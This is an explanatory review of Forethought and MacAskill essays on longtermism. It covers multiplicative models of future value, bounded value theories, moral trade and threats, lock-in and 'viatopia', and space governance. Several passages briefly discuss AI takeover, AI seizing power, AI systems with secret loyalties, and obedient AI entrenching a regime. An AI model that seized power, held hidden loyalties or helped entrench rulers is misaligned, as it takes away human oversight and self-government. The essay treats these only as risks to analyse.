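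Population is an even harder question. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a future with a hundred billion people could fall far short because a galaxy could support many times more. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. For example, 1,000 lives with a wellbeing of 5 each total 5,000, and 10 lives with a wellbeing of 100 each total 1,000, so the larger population is better on the total view. With a critical level of 10, the larger population is worth 1,000 × (5 − 10) = −5,000 and the smaller one is worth 10 × (100 − 10) = 900, so the smaller one is better.

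People would also have to decide what to do with other star systems. If whoever arrives first can keep them, a few people may end up owning almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many shares may go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of space untouched, while other people see a barren planet as a missed chance for billions of good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option would turn out well on most reasonable moral views.

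### Value as a product of factors

A person with good health, close friends and plenty of money can still have a bad life because of severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work in the same way, so that we should multiply its various qualities instead of adding them. If a future scores 70% on each of five factors, its value is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17, or about 17%.

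A future that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth is worth only 10%, although its average score is 82%.

In one toy model, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. If the best feasible future is defined as one that only one in 10,000 futures would beat, it is worth about 0.64. The average future therefore achieves about 5% of that, and fewer than one in a hundred achieves half.

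Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the factors are independent. If each society instead scored equally well on every factor, the average future would achieve about 17% of what is feasible, even if the average score on each factor stayed the same. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too.

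Carl Shulman, who worked with Thornley on the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, raised another problem in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If the future's value is the product of a great many factors, perfecting one achieves almost nothing because the others are still wrong. With five factors at 70%, perfecting one raises the value of the future from 17% to 24% of the maximum. With a hundred factors at 70%, the future is worth less than a trillionth of the maximum whether or not one is perfected. Shulman would therefore concentrate on worlds where better reasoning and bargaining will get most things right unless something, such as a capricious dictator, interferes. MacAskill agreed about a hundred factors but thought that with about five, useful work might still be possible.

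### Whether value has an upper limit

The total view is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good the world can be. It is also linear, because using twice as many resources equally well produces twice as much value. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

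Using all the galaxies would not be enough either if the best use of resources is much better than the usual ones, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably is. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but it suggests that the best experiences can be far better than the rest.

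If value has an upper limit, a hundred billion happy people might already be close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with such a limit are just as hard to satisfy as views without one. For example, if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so value still rises almost in proportion to what humanity contributes.

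The limit would have to apply only to the value humanity adds, and then it matters how we count suffering. Suppose g star systems are full of good lives and their combined value is g/(1 + g), so that one system gets halfway to the limit. Systems full of suffering count against the future by the same formula. We can apply the formula to good and bad systems separately, or subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying it.

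| Future | Counted separately | Bad subtracted first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 good system | 50% | 50% |
| 10²² good systems | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10²² good systems and 1 bad | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10²² good systems and 10 bad | 9% | almost 100% |
| 10²² + 1 good systems and 10²² bad | almost 0% | 50% |

If we count good and bad systems separately, one bad system among 10²² good ones cancels half the value of the future. Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a very good future easy to reach, but it also leads to the strange result in the last row, where one extra utopia raises the value of a universe that is half hell from zero to half the best possible. A view of this kind may also favour human extinction if there is no similar limit on how bad things can get.

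MacAskill has since developed his own bounded theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, set out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this theory, a good experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist, so the best future would contain an enormous variety of good experiences instead of endless copies of the best one. Total value has an upper limit because there are only so many kinds of worthwhile experience, but getting close to that limit would probably take trillions of trillions of different kinds, and a common-sense utopia would still be far below it.

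*The reified referent* reports that Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from variety as such, and that MacAskill answered that the value lies in the pattern and not in anyone's experience of it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for building the theory to match his moral intuitions instead of basing it on independent facts. He is open about this, and also admits that the theory has trouble with very bad worlds, because it implies that when there is already a vast amount of suffering, more of the same kind hardly counts.

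Someone unsure which theory is right might average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal weight to each of three views. On one, which is unbounded, the common-sense utopia achieves 0.01% of the value possible. On the other two, which are bounded, it achieves 80%. For this person, the average is about 53%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this simple average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the simple average would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about projects of a fixed size. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence,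 which makes the utopia look worse. But they draw no firm conclusion about which method is right, so their case for a very low percentage is much less secure than their case that something important could go wrong.

### Whether people would find the best future anyway

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might work out what the best future is and choose it, much as engineers set out to build aircraft and made them common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

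People's values may diverge in an abundant future, even though nearly everyone now values health, wealth and freedom, and many societies have turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women over the past few centuries. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people would do once they had plenty of both. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

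Past moral progress may also be a poor guide to the future. We naturally approve of the values we grew up with, and those values might have been different if China had industrialised first. Women and enslaved people could protest and organise, but chickens can't, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they disliked. Forethought argues that full agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, and even two hedonists might never agree on which experience is best.

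This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement, but values could still improve a great deal. A reader of a shorter version of the essay suggested that richer, happier people have more time to think about ethics, and that a few who care about moral truth could gradually persuade the rest. Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics competes with other uses of free time, even for the very rich, and that the most persuasive ideas may not be the true ones.

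### What very rich people do with their surplus

One person can enjoy only so much food or housing, so someone who became a billion times richer might spend almost everything on helping others, even if they cared about others only slightly. Forethought agrees that very rich people will spend most of their money on whatever they don't tire of, but argues that this need not be anything moral. They might want to own galaxies the way people collect stamps, or to make thousands of happy copies of themselves.

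Billionaires today have about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they earn $800 billion a year and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some people give far more. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged 80% of their shares. Today's billionaires are much poorer than the owners of galaxies would be, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of what those owners would do, but it doesn't suggest that great wealth by itself makes people generous.

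### Trade between people with different values

People who disagree about what matters can still make bargains. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority want as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and finm consider this kind of moral trade the most likely route to a future close to the best. AI might make such trades easier by reducing the effort of negotiation and enforcing contracts.

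Trade works less well if both groups always want more galaxies. Without trade, two such groups of equal size would each fill half the galaxies with what they value. Trade could at most double the value each group gets, and only if they found something almost ideal for both. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might agree to create beings that are blissful and wise, but two groups that worship different gods may find nothing to trade.

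A later essay, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), describes a bargain with much larger gains. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, so acting alone, they all choose copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is 1,000 times better for them than one galaxy of copies.

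The gain depends on how many people share power. If only ten people owned galaxies, the same agreement would leave each of them with a hundredth of what they would get from their own copies, so they would refuse it. Even among a million, everyone would prefer to keep making copies while the others built the civilisations. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. If a contract needs everyone to sign, one refusal stops it from taking effect, and if it needs only 90%, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Governments solve the problem today by taxing people, so Forethought favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can collect taxes.

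An abundant future could still fall far short for two reasons. People today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good each dollar does. If that continues, they won't give more when each dollar does more good. They might also agree to fund the wrong things. Someone who values their nation's good 100 times as much as the world's would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people on Earth. Other coalitions might pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers or for vast, empty nature reserves.

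### Threats

People could also bargain by threatening one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or not, and if Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer too. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people.

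A small number of threats could do great damage if suffering counts more than happiness. MacAskill estimates that it should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much. Suppose people spend 5% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 95% in the best possible way, and that a given amount of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness. The future is then worth 95 − 4 × 5 = 75% of the best feasible future at the lower weight and 95 − 10 × 5 = 45% at the higher. If threats use 10% of resources, these figures fall to 50% and −10%.

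MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. This estimate leaves out the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering.

### Futures worse than extinction

Leaving that risk out makes a large difference. In the model that multiplies factors, no factor can be negative, so the worst possible future is about as bad as extinction. But people could spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or keep enormous numbers of digital minds in misery. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, and a 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as the best is good. The expected value is

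0.99 × 10% − 0.01 × 1,000% = −0.1%.

A 1% risk is enough to cancel everything good about the other futures.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that such futures are neither negligible nor very unlikely. MacAskill suspects that making good futures better should still usually come first. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and notes that researchers have struggled to find practical ways to prevent vast suffering. That difficulty is a reason to fund this work less for now, but it doesn't make the risk small enough to ignore when estimating how good the future will be.

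### Whether a free and happy world is good enough

Moorhouse also cautioned that a low percentage need not mean a bleak future. A world with one part in 100,000 of the value of the best feasible one could still be far better than today's, and the joy and freedom of its people would be just as real.

Many people would be satisfied with such a world. Some want the future to stay recognisably human and see no loss if stranger and supposedly better beings never exist. Others want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to be free of anything abhorrent. On a person-affecting view, empty galaxies are no loss. Moorhouse thinks some positions like these are harder to defend than they look, but not hopeless. For people who hold any of these views, most of the future's value depends on avoiding catastrophe and sharing abundance fairly.

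Another participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that anyone should aim at them. Forethought itself expects humanity to miss, so this critic would rather make reliable improvements and settle for a very good society that is fairly easy to reach. That seems wise as long as people can keep improving what they have, but it would be a mistake if an early and popular decision, such as treating digital minds as property, later became impossible to reverse.

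## What could become permanent, and what to aim for first

Absolute monarchs ruled much of Europe for centuries, and almost none are left. If every law and ruler is eventually replaced, a bad early decision about digital minds would do harm for some generations and then stop mattering. People who reason this way often treat extinction as the one exception and conclude that preventing it is the only way to help the very distant future.

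In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the objection that our influence will "wash out". An effect has washed out by a certain date if it makes little or no predictable difference to how good the world is after that date.

### Whether only extinction lasts

MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special, because another species might well replace us. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that our extinction would leave this part of the universe empty. If the replacements would be as good as us, preventing extinction then does only a quarter as much good for the far future as it seems to. But anyone who expects them to be worse is already predicting the quality of a distant civilisation, which, according to the objection,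 we can't do.

AI takeover raises the same difficulty, because an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Preventing the takeover therefore mostly changes who runs the future. MacAskill sees no good reason for someone to be confident that this matters in the long run but refuse to judge whether it matters if the United States or China comes to dominate the world. He is right that these are the same kind of judgement, but we could still be much less sure about the second. Anyone who wants to improve the future has to know both which outcome is better and that it will last.

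The usual term for such an event is lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it by what we can predict. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain moment if many outcomes were possible before that moment and far fewer are likely after it. Other things can still change, so a regime could rewrite its laws often and still have locked in who writes them. A feature can also be locked in when the rulers are able to change it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

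### How AI could make a regime last

Regimes have fallen because rulers died, heirs wanted something different, soldiers disobeyed, or a rival or a new invention upset the balance of power. AI could weaken all of these causes.

A country that dominated the world after human-level AI arrived could use obedient AI to help its constitution last. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and try to enforce it. It would then make every military and police robot answer to that AI, which would stop anyone from building robots that didn't. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that the copies still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to letting the Supreme Court call up the ghost of James Madison and ask what he meant. Two countries could bind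 themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

The plan depends on solving alignment, since an AI that misread the constitution would enforce its misreading. The plan could also fail on questions the founders never considered. Madison, for example, had no opinion on whether a digital mind may vote, so an AI ruling on his behalf would have to make one up. After enough such rulings, the constitution might no longer be the one its founders wanted.

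Leaders might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with versions of himself. A cure for ageing would do much less to make a leader's rule permanent. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life would allow a long reign, but only a tiny part of a million years. Digital rulers with backups could last far longer, but they might quarrel, because a copy that had run the army for a century may not want the same things as one that had run the treasury.

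Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers could decide what they value, so even mortal rulers could choose their successors' values. A dictator who made every subject sincerely love the regime would need no secret police. Values could also become fixed in a free society. If moral views improve mainly because old people die and young people think differently, that progress would end if parents and companies gave every new mind today's values. People might also alter themselves, for example by making their faith immune to evidence. All this requires more precise control over values than AI developers have now, and rival developers would presumably choose different values.

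The remaining threat to a government's permanence is shocks from outside. Inventions would stop destabilizing governments once nothing important was left to invent, and superintelligent forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. A single world power would have no rivals. Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defending territory were always much easier than taking it. MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defensible, although castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. An attacker would have to cross light years in plain view, and the defender could surround the system with dust, which would wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light.

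A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that no culture could stay uniform across star systems when messages take years to arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that one culture would fill the galaxy, unless every colony had a copy of the same AI to enforce uniformity. The objection is weaker against the idea that ownership could last, because the owners of a star system can keep it however much their views change.

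The economist Robin Hanson points out in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That rules out a regime lasting forever, but one that lasted a billion years would still span the entire period behind Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

### From ten years to a million

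A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Some invented numbers show how much the doubling matters. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of surviving its first ten years. If it ran the same risk every decade, it would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of lasting 1,000 years. If each period were instead twice as long as the one before, with the same 95% chance of survival, it would have about a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of surviving 17 periods, which add up to more than a million years. Past dictators also used their time in power to strengthen their grip, and most still fell or died. The example works only if AI makes each extra year safer than the last.

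MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and others who take lock-in seriously admit that the evidence is thin. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

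Still, the objection works only if lock-in is nearly impossible. Someone who thinks a decision has only a 10% chance of lasting should value improving it a tenth as much as if it were certain to last. If the stakes are as large as longtermists believe, improving it would still be very valuable.

### Three decisions that might come early

Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board, and that if AI soon did more than 99% of all work, the board could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. Whether to hand power back would be up to the board. Other countries have some bargaining power now because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. They would lose much of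 that bargaining power once the leading project could build its own chip factories.

Decisions about the rights of digital minds could persist because people get used to them. A society that had grown rich by owning AIs would be reluctant to free them, and MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for freedom. Granting full political rights early could be just as hard to undo. A million digital minds, doubling in number every year, would outnumber today's 8.3 billion people in about 13 years and could then block any attempt to take their votes away. Intermediate options include protection from suffering, or a right to be paid without a right to vote. Paying AIs might give them less reason to seize power, though money and property would help them if they tried. MacAskill says he doesn't know what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like.

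The decision about who owns space could be the most durable of the three, if star systems really are easy to defend. It may also come sooner than people expect. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach. The Sun also gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured even a little of it could outgrow all the others without a war.

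The present rules for space are weak. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but leaves it unclear which private uses of resources are allowed. Barentine and Venkatesan argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (2026) that the institutions that have governed space since the Cold War no longer work as intended. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that, if nothing changes, whoever grabs a resource first will keep it.

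*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests getting countries to agree that the treaty makes such grabs illegal, or designing a better system in case the treaty breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also favours settling rules in advance, because a serious delay may need more international agreement than anyone can get. MacAskill's most modest idea is that new space laws should include a clause making any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose that today, so nobody knows whether the clause would survive once the claims became valuable.

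### Viatopia

If some decisions may be permanent and nobody knows what the best future is, it makes sense to aim for a society that can work it out. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces MacAskill's term for this, "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society can be expected to reach a near-best future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that an education will help.

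MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible future. His illustrative figures for our own society are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to 8%. With the same chance of survival, our society would need a Flourishing of 62.5% to qualify.

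Under this definition, a society can be a viatopia despite an alarming risk of extinction. One with a 60% chance of a future worth 90% and a 40% chance of extinction scores 54%, so it qualifies, while a perfectly safe society that is certain to end up at 45% doesn't. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would contain is more cautious than his definition. It includes very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, the ability to avoid war, open debate, and stable institutions that are hard to overturn.

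Utopians choose a final design and build towards it. MacAskill rejects this because past utopias look awful to later generations, and ours probably would too. The opposite approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. A commenter named Simon asked when this would lead to different choices from viatopia, since both favour health, wealth and safety. MacAskill's essay gives the example of whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who solves the most urgent problems first might choose the faster cures and unintentionally settle who rules as well.

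Ord and MacAskill earlier proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what to do with the future before committing itself. This is one possible viatopia, and another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of many communities that people can leave whenever they like. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the reflection must be long, because superintelligent advisers could get through centuries of argument quickly.

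David Mathers asked why we should expect to be any better at describing viatopia than utopia. That is easy to answer for some items on the list, since avoiding war helps almost any plan, but harder for the items about debate. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he doubts that most people can reflect on their values in a way that improves them. A society designed so that the better arguments win needs a view of what makes an argument better, and that view could be as mistaken as any vision of utopia. Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power, which is surprising given how much MacAskill worries about it elsewhere.

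### Keeping options open while others suffer

A society could have very little risk of catastrophe, debate its future honestly and rule nothing out, yet keep killing about a trillion farmed animals a year while it deliberates for a century. By MacAskill's definition, it could easily be a viatopia. The suffering of 100 trillion animals on one planet hardly changes an expected value that covers billions of galaxies, so the definition gives the society almost no reason to stop the killing.

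On some moral views the suffering would matter even in that sum, because no amount of later good can make up for it. MacAskill considers this possibility but thinks it has little practical importance. On other views, the example still shows that viatopia can't be the only goal. If we know that a society is a viatopia, we know that it is heading somewhere good, but we know very little about how it treats those alive on the way.

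The two aims seldom conflict. A ban on cages doesn't close off any future options, because a later parliament could repeal it. Releasing a new medicine doesn't either, so people needn't die of curable diseases during a long reflection about distant galaxies. The aims do conflict when the only way to stop some suffering is permanent. For example, making sure nobody tortures digital minds might require an AI with permanent power to inspect every computer. A society would then have to choose between tolerating cruelty for a while and giving up a freedom it might never get back.

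### What people could do now

MacAskill recommends giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that.

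Expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have, but they are less useful against someone who means to stay in power. If the escape velocity argument is right, a 20-year term gives a government plenty of time to secure its own renewal. Expiry also doesn't undo what was done while a law was in force. If a law lets companies settle other star systems until 2060, its expiry won't bring back the probes they have already sent.

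To limit concentrated power, MacAskill would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. He also favors buying military AI from several suppliers and testing for secret loyalties to particular leaders. Some of this conflicts with safety. A single project to build superintelligence might find it easier to avoid a race, but it would put a huge amount of power in one place.

MacAskill also notes an argument for having a single ruler. Suppose the future has value only if five decisions are all right. If five separate groups each make one decision, with a 70% chance of getting it right, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A single ruler with a 40% chance of getting all five right, who otherwise gets all five wrong, does better in expectation despite being worse at each decision. But the people most likely to seize power are unusually likely to be sadistic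 or narcissistic, and people who think they have found a wise ruler, or that they are one, are often wrong. Having one ruler would also lose the gains from trade between people with different values.

A slower transition would postpone many decisions at once, but a country that slows down fears that its rival won't. MacAskill is more hopeful than most, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the leaders of both the United States and China, and each country could probably detect the other's cheating and respond. Limits on new power stations or chip factories would be fairly easy to check, but software improvements would be much harder to detect. He also suggests that a country with a secure lead could slow down alone. However, a rival that believes the lead will be decisive has good reason to try to end that lead.

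AI could also help people deliberate, by checking facts, forecasting the effects of policies and advising officials. MacAskill suspects that slow procurement and distrust will lead governments to rely on such advice too little rather than too much. An independent agency could rate how well each model improves its users' judgement. It could test forecasts against what happened, but moral advice has no agreed answer to test against, so Wei Dai's objection applies again there. This proposal can start sooner than the other three, and it needs no treaty.

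### Whether anyone could agree on it

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we" in discussions of viatopia, arguing that if humanity could agree on where it wanted to go, it would have done so already. *Viatopia and Buy-In* answers that most people are satisfied once they have enough, so abundance should make them willing to accept safeguards and take time to reflect. That may well be true of most people, but one unsatisfied company can defeat a plan to leave the stars alone for now, so the plan also needs enforcement.

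Simon thinks a good future could emerge mostly from markets, without anyone designing it, if governments prevented monopolies and taxed anything that harmed others. Ord replied that the theorem behind this idea shows less than people think. Even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which can be true when one person has everything and 8 billion are miserable. Simon agreed that redistribution would be essential. Markets also respond only to those who have something to spend, which excludes farmed animals and digital minds that people own.

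He also suggests letting many kinds of society compete, under rules that help societies spread if life in them is good. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains what could go wrong if nobody enforced any rules in space. Settlers might waste vast resources racing for territory. One society might discover a way to destroy everything around it, if physics allows that. Another might create suffering on an enormous scale, and if star systems are easy to defend, its neighbours couldn't stop it. With 10²² star systems, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this happening in each would lead to about 10 billion cases.

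Punishment would come too late, because news can take millions of years to travel between galaxies. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent guard, stronger than anything the colony could build. The guard would prevent theft of territory, cosmic destruction and mass suffering, and would stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

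Forethought accepts that this would be a lock-in, but says it may be close to the smallest one that would avoid disaster. If every guard had the same design, one flaw could endanger every colony. Varied designs would avoid that, but would make at least one faulty design more likely. With 1,000 independent designs, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 63% chance that at least one has such a flaw. The guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but that would end the protection against mass suffering. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only their narrow code.

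Hanson makes a similar complaint about MacAskill's plans for Earth, which he thinks need a central power able to hold back change and limit competition between values. Any ban on permanent rule does need an enforcer, who might refuse to give up power. But the proposals differ greatly in how much they would make permanent. A 20-year ban on claiming other star systems would close off very little and could lapse if it proved foolish. People would have to get the guards right before the first probe left, so they have good reason to try the temporary ban first and use the time to find out whether they need the guards.
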